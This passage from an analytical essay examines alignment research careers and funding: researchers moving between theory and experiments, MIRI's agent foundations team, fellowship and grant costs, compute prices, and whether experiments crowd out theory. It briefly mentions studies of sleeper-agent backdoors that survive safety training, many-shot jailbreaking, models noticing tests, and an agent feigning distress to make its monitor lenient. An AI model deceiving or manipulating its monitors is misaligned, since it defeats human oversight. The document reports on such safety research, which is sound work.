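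Theoretical skills may also stay useful longer than experimental ones. A proof method from 2015 still works, while much of the software that experimenters used then is obsolete. If so, a mathematician can return to theory after five years of experiments more easily than an experimenter can return to experiments after five years of theory.

### Researchers who crossed over

Evan Hubinger is a well-known example of a theorist who moved to empirical work. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he had studied how training could produce a model with its own goals. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, he argued that it can often make sense for a safety-minded company to build cutting-edge models and do its safety research on them, especially if it avoids publishing advances in capabilities. He was quite uncertain about Anthropic's overall strategy, and he remained affiliated with MIRI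 as a research associate.

Hubinger had to work with new methods and colleagues, but he could keep studying the same question. His earlier theory had described why hidden bad behaviour might survive training. At Anthropic, he led a 2024 experiment that deliberately gave language models such behaviour and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it. Much of his judgement therefore stayed useful, and experienced engineers could help with the rest.

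In the comments on his post, Hubinger said that he had nothing against MIRI but wished it would hire more researchers, because he thought its hiring standards were too high. A shortage of jobs in theoretical research can thus limit theoretical work even when capable people want to do it, regardless of what empirical teams offer.

Paul Christiano and Jacob Hilton went the other way, from empirical work at OpenAI to theoretical research at ARC. But both had doctorates in theoretical subjects, so they were returning to a skill they already had. First-hand accounts of engineers who became alignment theorists without that kind of training are hard to find. This may be because learning theory late is difficult, or because most engineers never wanted to make the move.

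Whole organisations can also change direction. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says the institute concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and shifted its primary focus in 2017 to new, engineering-heavy research directions. It pursued these until 2020, then spent several years reconsidering its options before choosing policy and public communication.

In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee speaking personally thought the agent foundations team had been a clear success at the time, with ideas that became basic to how people in AI safety discuss agency. The employee also thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. It is unclear how much that push overlapped with the engineering-heavy work, and it may have failed for reasons other than the difficulty of switching. Still, MIRI had no guarantee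 that moving away from pure theory would bring faster results.

### The end of MIRI's agent foundations team

MIRI stopped employing the theorists on its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the organization had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. MIRI made communication and policy its top priority, while continuing to support some technical research.

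According to MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), senior leaders considered giving the agent foundations team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with separate, restricted funding, but decided that parting ways made more sense. In the discussion below the newsletter, a MIRI staff member explained that the leadership no longer had enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but still thought it was good that the work existed. The team left because MIRI was moving its efforts to policy and had lost confidence in the theory, not because empirical alignment research displaced it.

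One commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. An organisation devoted to agent foundations could raise its own money and set its own agenda, without depending on leaders who doubted the work. The commenter tried to help set one up, but the theorists had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda. Others thought researchers might do better working separately on their own agendas. The new Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) later applied for funding on behalf of several former members but received only small amounts, so individuals were again applying separately.

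Demski (2024) was one of them and describes his experience in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. In August, he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. The discussions leading to the closure, then grant applications and a job search, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He opened a page where readers could pay for his work directly, though he didn't expect it to become his main income, and went back to research.

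Demski thus lost months of output without changing his kind of work. His choice is also some evidence that theorists in the talent pool do not switch readily to empirical work. When MIRI withdrew its salaries, theoretical work became much less attractive to the team, while empirical jobs stayed as they were. Theorists with only a slight preference for theory would likely have switched. Instead, the team set out to continue as independent researchers, and Demski did so without a secure income.

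This suggests that empirical teams could not easily have hired agent foundations researchers. But MIRI's team had only about ten members, and there is no public record of what each of them did in the following years. They also worked on the part of alignment theory furthest from real models, so a learning theorist in the same position might have taken an experimental job within weeks.

### Should theorists switch?

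In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in an online discussion that most of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover was empirical, measured both by hours of work and by the credit it would eventually deserve. Among researchers who shared her picture of the problem, she tended to be more excited about work on machine-learning experiments than about theory. The main theoretical research that excited her was ARC's, but she disclosed a large conflict of interest because she is married to Christiano.

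Cotra was dissatisfied with the experiments people were doing. She thought many experimenters didn't share her view of the problem and so worked on less central difficulties.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed mainly with her preference for having like-minded researchers run experiments. He thought five years of empirical alignment research had mostly made AI systems more capable and had barely advanced alignment, apart from some work on making models transparent. He expected many useful experiments eventually, but not yet. He also asked how she could be unexcited by theory when theoretical arguments had persuaded her and others that the problem existed.

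Cotra replied that she was talking about what people should do next, not about the past. She valued the arguments that had identified the problem, but she was much less excited by attempts to solve it through theory, such as MIRI's work on embedded agency (how to reason about an agent that is part of the world it acts on). Little empirical work excited her either, but even less theoretical work did, and it seemed to her that people who shared her views did better when they ran experiments.

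A later comment in the thread valued experiments for a different reason, which is what the people running them gain. Readers may learn very little from a paper on having AI systems criticise each other's answers, but the team that wrote it has learned how to do this and has built software that the next team can improve. If that is right, part of an experiment's value stays with the people who ran it. A theorist who switches to experiments late starts without that experience, and experimental work loses much of it when an experimenter leaves for theory.

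Cotra compared different people, who had probably chosen the kind of work they were better at, as in the Roy model. This weakens the evidence for her preference. Experimenters who shared her views may have done well because they were good at experiments, and a theorist with the same views might do badly after switching. Her advice is most useful to people who can choose between the two, especially newcomers and the few experienced researchers who are good at both.

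Converting theorists would also add little, because McAleese's narrow count includes only 12. If one in ten of the roughly 600 other researchers turned to problems that Cotra considers central, about 60 more people would be working on them. By her diagnosis, then, changing what experimenters study would help more than recruiting theorists, though Myers's results suggest that changing topics isn't easy either.

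Cotra doesn't seem to have publicly revised her comparison since 2022. Experimenters can now study models that reason at length and act on their own. This weakens Habryka's objection that useful experiments were not yet possible, but it doesn't address his worry that such experiments also make AI systems more capable.

### Coding tools for theorists

AI coding tools could make switching take much less time. If they cut the time a theorist needs to become a useful experimenter from a year to four months, and she is 25% more productive afterwards, she would make up for the lost work within 20 months of starting the switch instead of five years. She might not need to switch at all, because she could test an idea in a spare week and return to her proof.

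The most direct evidence from alignment comes from Timaeus, which reports that AI assistants are central to both its calculations and its experiments. But Timaeus already employed strong experimenters who could check the assistants' output. Nobody seems to have measured whether theorists without such colleagues now run more experiments, or whether the experiments they run are good.

Trials with professional programmers give mixed results. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. This is weak evidence about theorists in late 2026, because the tools have improved enormously and a theorist without them would often write no code at all.

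The larger problem may be that AI assistance hinders learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 mostly junior software engineers wrote programs with a Python library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. A theorist who relies on an assistant may therefore complete her experiment without learning how to do experimental work herself.

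An assistant can write a program that runs without errors but measures the wrong thing. For example, if a scoring script counts crashes as refusals, a theorist who has never worked with such scripts may mistake the crashes for a real rise in refusals and start building a theory on it. She would still need an experienced colleague to check the work, but this takes an hour or two of the colleague's time instead of several weeks.

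AI tools may also influence which experiments theorists choose. FQxI reports on a study in *Nature* that found that scientists who used AI published more, but that AI tools favoured established fields over new ones. The study covered science in general and didn't look at people changing methods. If the pattern holds in alignment, an AI assistant would help most with standard experiments on language models, where there is plenty of code to imitate, and less with the unusual measurements that a new theory tends to require.

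If switching became easier, more people would be able to do both kinds of work, which could increase competition for theorists. An interpretability team might now make an offer to a mathematician it would once have rejected for weak programming. But the tools that make switching easier also reduce how many programmers the team needs, so it might make fewer offers overall.

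## What a year of each kind of work costs

A researcher would cost her employer more doing experiments than doing theory, even if she could switch between them without losing any time, because experiments also require compute and often an engineer's help. A funder who knows the difference can work out how much theory they could fund for the cost of one experimenter.

Most publicly available figures are either allowances a programme offers each researcher or amounts a group requests from a funder. Records of what individual researchers actually spent are hard to find.

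### What fellowships offer

Iliad's autumn 2026 fellows, who do applied mathematics, receive $6,000 a month for travel and housing. The programme's announcement lists no compute budget. MATS offers its winter 2027 fellows a stipend of $6,400 a month and also pays for their housing, meals and travel. Their compute budget is up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and up to $8,000 a month on the others.

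The Anthropic Fellows Program supports people for four months of empirical safety research under Anthropic mentors. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, the company advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute. For the first cohort, in March 2025, it offered a stipend of $2,100 a week and about $10,000 a month for compute, human data and other research costs.

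MATS has changed its terms faster. It says its summer 2026 fellows got $15,000 and a $12,000 compute budget for the whole 12 weeks. For the autumn, it offered $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for compute.

The table scales all these allowances up to a year, although none of the fellowships lasts that long.

| Programme | Stipend per year | Compute per year | Compute ÷ stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
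| Iliad Fellowship, autumn 2026 | $72,000 | None mentioned | – |
| MATS, summer 2026 | $65,000 | $52,000 | 0.8 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $60,000 | $96,000 | 1.6 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical tracks | $76,800 | Up to $192,000 | Up to 2.5 |
| Anthropic Fellows, first cohort, 2025 | $109,200 | About $120,000, with other costs | 1.1 |
| Anthropic Fellows, mid-2026 | $200,200 | About $180,000 | 0.9 |

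An Anthropic fellow costs $308,200 a year more than an Iliad fellow on these terms, and $128,200 of the difference is pay rather than compute. The stipends aren't quite comparable, because Iliad's covers travel and housing, while MATS pays for those separately. Comparing fellows within MATS avoids this problem. Excluding living costs, a technical fellow there would cost $76,800 a year with no compute and $268,800 with the full compute allowance.

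Researchers commonly rent Nvidia's H100 chips by the hour. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74 an hour for one in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, the MATS ceiling would pay for eight H100s running day and night, and Anthropic's allowance would pay for seven or eight.

An Anthropic fellow's compute budget would not come close to covering the training of a frontier model. Fellows mainly use open models and companies' public APIs. Only staff at the large AI companies can run alignment experiments on the training of frontier models, and none of these companies seems to publish a compute budget per alignment researcher. The costs below are therefore for people who query frontier models from outside.

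### What projects ask for

Many experiments need much less than these allowances. In Manifund's *Compute funding for five mentored AI safety research projects*, a doctoral student asks for $83,332 to cover the research expenses of five projects led by people he mentors. Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, approved the request. The project budgets range from $8,298 to $22,200. They include conference travel but not salaries, because other sources already fund the researchers' time.

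One of the five projects trains language models with 39 million to 7 billion parameters to see how teaching a model a new skill differs from drawing out one it already has. It needs about 4,050 processor-hours, or roughly $11,000 at the H100 price above. Another uses 1,250 H100-hours, or about $3,400, to examine how models with 27 and 32 billion parameters represent different characters. A third tests whether an AI agent that expresses distress can make the model monitoring it more lenient. That project rents no processors and spends about $10,000 on queries to eight frontier and open models.

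Querying frontier models therefore needn't cost more than training small ones. Two projects of this size in a year would cost an experimenter about $17,000 to $44,000, far below the MATS ceiling.

The student also asked for a 20% contingency because runs fail and researchers revise their prompts. Theorists waste effort too, but their failed proofs don't add cloud computing costs.

A 2024 request from Timaeus includes salaries and support as well. In Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, the group asked for $670,000 to employ 3.4 full-time researchers and research assistants for eight months, which is about 2.3 researcher-years. Dividing each item by the researcher-years gives:

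| Item | Requested per researcher-year |
|---|---|
| Researcher's pay | $157,000 |
| Core team and support staff | $64,000 |
| Fiscal sponsorship and buffer | $37,000 |
| Compute | $24,000 |
| Travel and retreats | $13,000 |
| Total | $296,000 |

(The items are rounded.) Compute made up only 8% of the request, although Timaeus planned experiments on open models with billions of parameters. If the same people had only proved theorems and spent nothing on compute, each researcher-year would still have cost about $271,000.

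Donors gave $80,680, so the table describes a plan rather than what Timaeus spent. A few records show money that organisations did receive, but not the cost per researcher. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025 and only $100,000 in compute credits with a stated value, so MATS presumably pays for most of its compute allowances in cash. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a July 2026 award of $600,000 specifically for compute, but Epoch AI measures progress in AI and isn't an alignment group.

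### Engineers and overheads

An experimenter often relies on an engineer to build and maintain the software. In late 2025, Timaeus advertised a research engineer post at $70,000 to $140,000 a year. An engineer at the midpoint of that range who supports three researchers costs $35,000 per researcher, more than the compute in Timaeus's request. Engineers aren't necessarily cheaper than scientists, since Timaeus offered both $50 to $100 an hour in early 2026.

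UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* counts both engineers and researchers as personnel. Applicants can claim overheads, which include general running costs, at 20% of their labour costs. The next table uses that rule to compare three researchers who each earn $100,000.

| Yearly cost | Theorist | Experimenter on small open models | Experimenter querying frontier models | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
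| Salary | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Assumption |
| Compute | – | $24,000 | $180,000 | Request; allowance |
| Engineering | – | $35,000 | $35,000 | A third of an advertised salary |
| Overheads | $20,000 | $27,000 | $27,000 | 20% of labour |
| Total | $120,000 | $186,000 | $342,000 | |

The compute figures come from Timaeus's request and Anthropic's 2026 allowance. On these assumptions, an experimenter who works on small models costs about one and a half times as much as a theorist, and an experimenter with Anthropic's allowance costs nearly three times as much. The last figure is the least certain, since the Manifund project that queried eight models needed only about $10,000.

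### The exchange rate

A simpler calculation leaves out engineers and overheads. If salary is $s$ and yearly compute is $c$, a theorist costs $s$ and an experimenter costs $s + c$. One experimental researcher-year therefore costs

$$\frac{s + c}{s} = 1 + \frac{c}{s}$$

theoretical ones. Suppose that a funder has £1 million, which is as much as any single grant that UK AISI's Alignment Project awarded in 2025, and that salaries are £100,000.

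| Compute per experimenter | Exchange rate | Experimenters for £1 million | With 20% overheads on salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 1 | 10 | 8.3 |
| £100,000 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| £400,000 | 5 | 2 | 1.9 |

The same £1 million would pay for ten theorists, or 8.3 with overheads.

Overheads on salaries reduce the exchange rate, because a theorist incurs them too. With overheads of 20%, an experimenter who uses £100,000 of compute costs as much as 1.8 theorists, instead of 2. Timaeus's request had large support costs and little compute, so its exchange rate was only about 1.1. The fellowships that offer compute provide 0.8 to 2.5 times the value of the stipend in compute, so their exchange rates, ignoring overheads, are between 1.8 and 3.5. None of them reaches the 5 in the last row, though some work inside AI companies surely exceeds it.

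The earlier toy model had a fixed number of researcher-years, $t + e = N$. With a fixed budget $B$ instead, the constraint becomes

$$t + \left(1 + \frac{c}{s}\right) e = \frac{B}{s}.$$

If output is again $R = t \times e$, the best plan spends half the budget on each kind of work. With £1 million and no compute costs, that pays for five theorists and five experimenters, and output is 25. If each experimenter needs £100,000 of compute, the same budget pays for five theorists and two and a half experimenters, and output falls to 12.5. At £400,000 of compute each, it pays for five theorists and one experimenter, and output is 5. In this model, more expensive compute reduces output per researcher but doesn't change the best number of theorists. That result depends on multiplying the two kinds of work together. A funder who thought one could largely replace the other would hire more theorists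 as compute became more expensive.

### Is mathematical work cheap?

One commenter in an online discussion of mathematical AI safety argued that such work is probably far cheaper than alignment research that needs skilled programmers and a lot of compute. The commenter compared it to biology, where the mathematical theory of evolution costs much less to fund than empirical work on genomes.

A year of a theorist's work costs $120,000, compared with $186,000 for an experimenter working on small models. For these researchers, the claim that theory is far cheaper is right about the direction but exaggerates the difference. It is more accurate for experimenters who spend six figures on compute.

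The yearly cost also leaves out training. According to Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Iliad Fellowship*, a listing with an AI-generated summary, applicants must have reached doctoral or postdoctoral level in mathematics, physics or a related field. Universities and governments have usually paid for that training, so it costs an alignment funder nothing. Under its guidance, UK AISI likewise does not pay for training and expects teams to have the skills already.

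A funder that supports theorists while they learn pays more for each year of useful work. If someone draws full pay for $\tau$ years of learning and then does $H$ years of useful work, each useful year costs $1 + \tau/H$ times the yearly figure. With two years of learning and ten of work, the theorist's $120,000 becomes $144,000. With six years of each, it becomes $240,000, more than the cost of the experimenter on small models, even if she also spends six months learning on full pay. Six years of learning isn't absurd, given Altair's six-year estimate for a substantial body of results, but he was doing research during those years and not only studying.

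### Cost per result

The cost of funding a researcher differs from the cost of getting a result. Six years at Iliad's allowance would cost $432,000, and a theorist might have nothing usable at the end. Four months of an Anthropic fellowship cost about $127,000 in stipend and compute. Anthropic says more than 65% of the program's 200 or more fellows have published work from it. At that rate, the 2026 terms imply a cost of up to about $195,000 per fellow with published work. This excludes mentors' time, which may be the most expensive part.

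A published paper is a much lower standard than Altair's body of results, so these two sums don't show that experiments are cheaper. They do show that the yearly cost of work is a poor guide to its cost per result. If results were equally valuable, the theorist in the comparison above would have to produce at least 65% as many as the experimenter on small models to be cheaper per result, or 35% as many as the one with Anthropic's allowance. But nobody has a good way to judge whether a theorem about backdoors is worth more than a set of sabotage tests.

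Ambitious theory also carries a high risk of complete failure. Christiano gives ARC's most ambitious goals a 10% chance of success. At those odds, a funder who supported ten independent programmes could expect one to succeed, so the expected cost of a success is that of ten programmes. Less ambitious results along the way would lower that cost.

Experimental projects can also fail to deliver what they promised. Timaeus proposed four projects in its 2024 request and reported on them in its final update in August 2026. It never did the project on many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of examples in a prompt overcomes a model's safety training. It didn't build its planned backdoor detector, though someone else succeeded with a similar project. The work on evaluations went into a study that Timaeus never published, though some of the ideas survived in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*.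 The fourth project, on whether training favours simple solutions, led to a position paper and to continuing work connected with *Patterning*. Nobody can calculate what each of these results cost, because Timaeus received about an eighth of the money it had requested and also drew on other grants.

### Paying for scarce people

Theory could also become expensive if few people can do it and other employers want them. With salaries of $s_T$ for theorists and $s_E$ for experimenters, and ignoring overheads and engineers, theory stops being cheaper when

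$$s_T > s_E + c.$$

A theorist who earns $125,000 costs more than an experimenter who earns $100,000 and uses $24,000 of compute, so a fairly small salary premium can cancel the saving on compute. If the experimenter uses $180,000 of compute, the theorist would have to earn more than $280,000 to cost more.

The published terms don't suggest that mathematicians in alignment are paid such a premium. According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, a six-week residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad offered $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority, or up to $2,500 a week. Outside alignment, Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* offered $20,000 to $30,000 for a ten-week summer fellowship in 2026, or up to $3,000 a week. Both top rates are below the $3,850 a week that Anthropic pays its fellows, who do experiments.

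These stipends are what programmes offer, which may differ from what it would take to attract a particular person. Mathematicians who apply to Iliad already want to do this work, whereas a leading complexity theorist with an offer from an AI company might cost several times as much.

Groups that start from theory can also become very large. The essay *When you donate can matter more than where* puts Resolution's 2026 funding at $160 million. Timaeus, which has since merged into Resolution, raised $599,700 in 2023. Resolution combines theory with experiments, and the total doesn't separate salaries from compute, so it doesn't show what theory alone costs. But it suggests that a theory-led organisation can need much more than a few salaries.

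### Have cheaper chips lowered experimental budgets?

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, a rate that doubles performance per dollar every 1.7 years. If the savings had reached experimenters in full, running the same experiments would have taken a compute budget of about $45,000 instead of $100,000 after two years.

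The savings haven't reached people who rent, as most small groups do. In 2026, demand for AI services pushed rental prices up, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise for the H100. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported rises since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

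Querying models through a company's interface is a separate market, where the price per word for a given quality of model has generally fallen. But the strongest models now generate far more text before they answer, so an experiment on the latest models can cost more than a similar one did on earlier models.

Compute allowances have risen along with GPU rental prices. Anthropic's allowance rose from about $10,000 a month for its first cohort to about $15,000 for its mid-2026 cohorts, and it is still about $15,000 for the cohort starting in January 2027. If the price of renting an H100 rose by 35% over 2026, $15,000 would rent about a quarter fewer hours at the end of the year than at the start.

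At MATS, the compute allowance rose from the equivalent of $1,000 a week in summer 2026 to a maximum of about $3,700 a week for winter 2027. Even if the whole 35% rise in H100 rents came between those two cohorts, a fellow with the maximum allowance could rent about 2.7 times as many H100 hours as before, and so run larger experiments or more of them. There are no public figures on how much of the allowance fellows use.

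Some experiments have grown. When Timaeus made its 2024 request, it had estimated local learning coefficients for models with up to hundreds of millions of parameters, and by the next year for models with up to 6.9 billion. Researchers study larger models partly because the largest models in use keep growing, and results from very small models may not apply to them. As long as the largest models keep growing, researchers will probably use cheaper computation to run bigger experiments before they use it to cut their budgets.

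## Whether spending on experiments reduces spending on theory

An experimenter who costs as much as two or three theorists doesn't necessarily deprive anyone of a theory post. Crowding out is a fall in one kind of work caused by spending on another, compared with what would otherwise have happened. The claim that experiments crowd out theory rests on five premises:

1. Experiments cost more per researcher than theory does.
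2. The same budget pays for both.
3. That budget doesn't grow when experimenters ask for more.
4. The money that pays for compute could have paid theorists.
5. There were theorists able to use it.

Published costs support the premise that experiments cost more than theory, but the argument barely depends on it. If the two cost the same, each experimenter would still take the place of one theorist, and the extra cost only makes the loss larger. The other premises are true of only some budgets.

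### Cash and credits at the Alignment Project

Theorists and experimenters draw on the same money in UK AISI's Alignment Project, which gave grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, UK AISI designs each package case by case, and compute credits are separate from the cash.

Grantees can also spend the cash on compute. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists access to computing resources, along with payroll, among the costs a grant may cover. Grant money that an experimenter spends on compute could therefore have paid a theorist.

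The compute credits come from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and other providers, and they can't be used to pay salaries. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names Anthropic as one of the providers. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board for AI Security Institute’s Alignment* (2025) quotes the launch announcement, which offered compute worth up to £5 million.

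Experimenters start to use up theorists' money only when the credits run out. If the fund supports $e$ experimenter-years that each need compute worth $c$, and has credits worth $K$, the cash that goes on compute is

$$\max(0,\; e c - K).$$

Suppose the fund supports 100 experimenter-years. Credits of £5 million would then cover £50,000 of compute for each. Timaeus's 2024 request, at about £18,000 per researcher-year, is well within that. But if every experimenter used as much compute as Anthropic allows its fellows, roughly £134,000 a year, the fund would have to spend another £8.4 million in cash, enough to pay 70 theorists for a year at £120,000 each, including overheads.

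Two descriptions of awards suggest that grantees spend little of the cash on compute. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that two of its researchers will each receive $165,000 for a year, plus specialised computing resources. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen says that its award will fully support five researchers for two years. Even if this was one of the largest grants, at £1 million, it provides at most £100,000 per researcher per year, so most of it must go on salaries. The ELLIS team does empirical work, but it competes with theorists for the fund's cash mainly to pay its researchers.

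It is unclear whether the credits are part of the £27 million total. Transformer describes compute as one of the ways the original £15 million would support research. If £5 million of the total is credits, the average award contains about £370,000 in cash instead of £450,000.

### How free compute can cost a theorist her grant

Donated compute can harm theorists even though it could never have funded their work. Suppose a funder values a year of theory at 10 and a year of experiments at 15. Each researcher earns £100,000, and the experimenter also needs £100,000 of compute. If the funder pays for everything, theory yields 10 per £100,000 and the experiment yields 7.5, so the theorist gets the grant. If a cloud company donates the compute, the experiment yields 15 per £100,000 of the funder's money, so the experimenter gets the grant.

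Donated compute improves an experimenter's ranking only if the funder compares value with cost. The AI Security Institute told applicants that the size of a request would not affect their chances if they fully justified it. If reviewers really do ignore cost, donated compute just saves money that the fund can spend on somebody else, quite possibly a theorist.

Ignoring cost can also hurt theorists, because an experiment that needs £1 million in cash can displace 20 theory projects at £50,000 each without being 20 times as good. It isn't clear how far reviewers ignored cost in practice. *How to apply* lists the amount requested as one factor in funding decisions, and each funder in the coalition can score applications by its own criteria.

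### Which projects won

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in 13. When applicants asked, it said it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies.

The table classifies eight of the awards by the output promised in their public descriptions. A project is theoretical if that output is a formal model or an argument, empirical if it is a system or a result from working with models, and mixed if it includes both a mathematical method and its use on models. Three of the descriptions come from UK AISI, and the rest from Amii, the ELLIS Institute and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

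| Project | Promised product | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Van Roy) | A general model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system | Theoretical |
| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann, Morris and colleagues) | Economic models of how an AI system adapts to its users, and of designing what it remembers | Theoretical |
| Energy Conserving Descent (Silverstein and Ganguli) | A more predictable way of training, with tests at scale | Mixed |
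| Long-tail failures (Jiang) | Statistical methods for measuring rare errors in language models | Mixed |
| Emergent misalignment (Kong) | A test of whether a statistical form of fine-tuning corrects bad behaviour | Empirical |
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | An AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them | Empirical |
| Test awareness (Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping) | Findings on models' ability to notice that someone is testing them | Empirical |
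| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Duchi, Van Roy and Johari) | An account of the data that agents need to reflect honest human preferences | Theoretical or mixed |

Some of these labels are debatable. LawZero's project, for instance, depends heavily on an argument about why a system trained to have little agency would be safer. UK AISI picked three of the eight projects to show its range, and the others had institutions that publicised them, so the eight are not a random sample. Even if they were, finding two theoretical projects among eight would be compatible with a true share of theoretical projects between 3% and 65%.

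The table shows that theory still received funding alongside experiments, but not whether it would have received more if experimenters had asked for less. The most useful figures for answering that would be how many of the 41 proposals that reached the shortlist and failed were theoretical, and how many of those failed only because the money ran out. UK AISI doesn't appear to have published these figures.

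The fund seems to have been friendlier to theory than most. It sought out fields it thought the safety community underrated. According to UK AISI, two of its advisers, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, publicly support it because they want alignment methods with provable guarantees. If experiments crowd out theory even there, they probably do so at other funders too, but finding no crowding out there wouldn't show that other funders avoid it.

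### Foundations and shared clusters

Private foundations have fewer divisions between cash and compute. Coefficient Giving, a large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about three times that amount.

Before Open Philanthropy committed money to one early grant for experiments, it could have spent all of it on theorists instead. The foundation recommended $425,800 to the Fund for Alignment Research for work on misalignment in language models. The grant covered both salaries and equipment, and Ethan Perez, who led the organisation, planned to hire four engineers.

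A foundation with a large endowment is less likely to have a fixed budget than a government fund, which has to divide what its sponsors have given it. The foundation can decide to spend more this year if it sees more good proposals. Theorists then lose money to experimenters only if the foundation has set a total for the whole field, or if its staff are too busy assessing experiments to read theorists' proposals.

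The computing cluster run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, is at the other extreme. It provides processor time but no cash. Researchers can use it only for machine-learning safety projects that CAIS has approved in advance, and CAIS suspends people who run anything else. Those with full project access have no limit on total processors or hours, but each job must finish within 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer one, and the scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many processors.

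When CAIS admits another experimenter to the cluster, other experimenters may have to wait longer, particularly before conference deadlines, but theorists lose nothing. Theorists could have lost funding earlier, when a donor decided to pay for a cluster instead of salaries. Money for compute can therefore be redirected to salaries only before the donor commits it.

The value of the credits overstates how much money theorists could have received instead. A cloud company that donates £5 million of processor time, priced at its normal rates, gives up less than £5 million, especially if some of its machines would have been idle. Without the option of giving credits, it might have given a smaller amount of cash, or nothing.

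### Whether the budget grows

The Alignment Project's budget grew from £15 million at its launch in July 2025 to £27 million at its first awards in February 2026. OpenAI provided £5.6 million ($7.5 million) of the increase. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant increases the number of already-vetted projects the fund can support in the current round. At the average of £450,000 per award, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and OpenAI's contribution would have paid for another 12.

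OpenAI gave the money to a fund that already had a large pool of proposals and expert reviewers. If experimenters made up much of that pool, they may have helped attract money that theorists then shared, though this doesn't mean that the budget grows whenever experimenters ask for more. OpenAI also said it wanted to support conceptual and theoretical ideas that might not fit any one organisation's plans, in case today's dominant methods don't scale as expected. So a company that spends heavily on experiments probably increased spending on theory by at least a few projects.

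The growth may not last. In February 2026, the UK government said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round would open that summer. UK AISI now thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Theorists who narrowly lost to experimenters in the first round may therefore be unable to apply to a second.

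Large sums have also gone to programmes with a strong mathematical side. In 2024 ARIA, the British agency that funds research on provably safe AI, announced £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, almost four times the Alignment Project's launch budget. Although this money covers more than theory, it makes it hard to argue that public funding for alignment is fixed and that every new experiment therefore leaves less for other work.

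### Compute inside AI companies

At the large AI companies, alignment experiments compete for processors with the training and running of products. A company can order more chips, but they take time to arrive, so in the short run any processor time used for alignment experiments is unavailable for other work.

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to its new Superalignment team, which was to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that it had never received the promised share.

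Less is known about 2025 and 2026. OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment and devotes much of its internal effort to methods that should improve along with the models, but it doesn't say what share of its compute goes to alignment. In 2025, OpenAI's safety work was spread over several teams, and Arb Research found no named successor to the Superalignment team and no public alignment agenda. None of the large companies appears to have published a figure comparable to the 20% pledge, so outsiders can't tell whether alignment's share of compute has risen or fallen.

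If a company gives alignment experiments less compute, it doesn't automatically spend more on theory. The processors go back to product training, and a manager who wants to hire a theorist still needs separate approval for the salary.

In principle, an AI company could rent out the chips it sets aside for alignment and hire theorists with the proceeds. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s and sets aside 20% of them. At the rental price of $2.74 an hour, those 20,000 chips would bring in about $480 million a year, enough to pay 1,600 theorists $300,000 each. McAleese's broad count found 28 theorists in the whole field. The company could hire ten more with the rent from about 125 chips, or 0.1% of its total, with no noticeable effect on its experiments. The cost of compute is therefore very unlikely to be why such a company employs few theorists.

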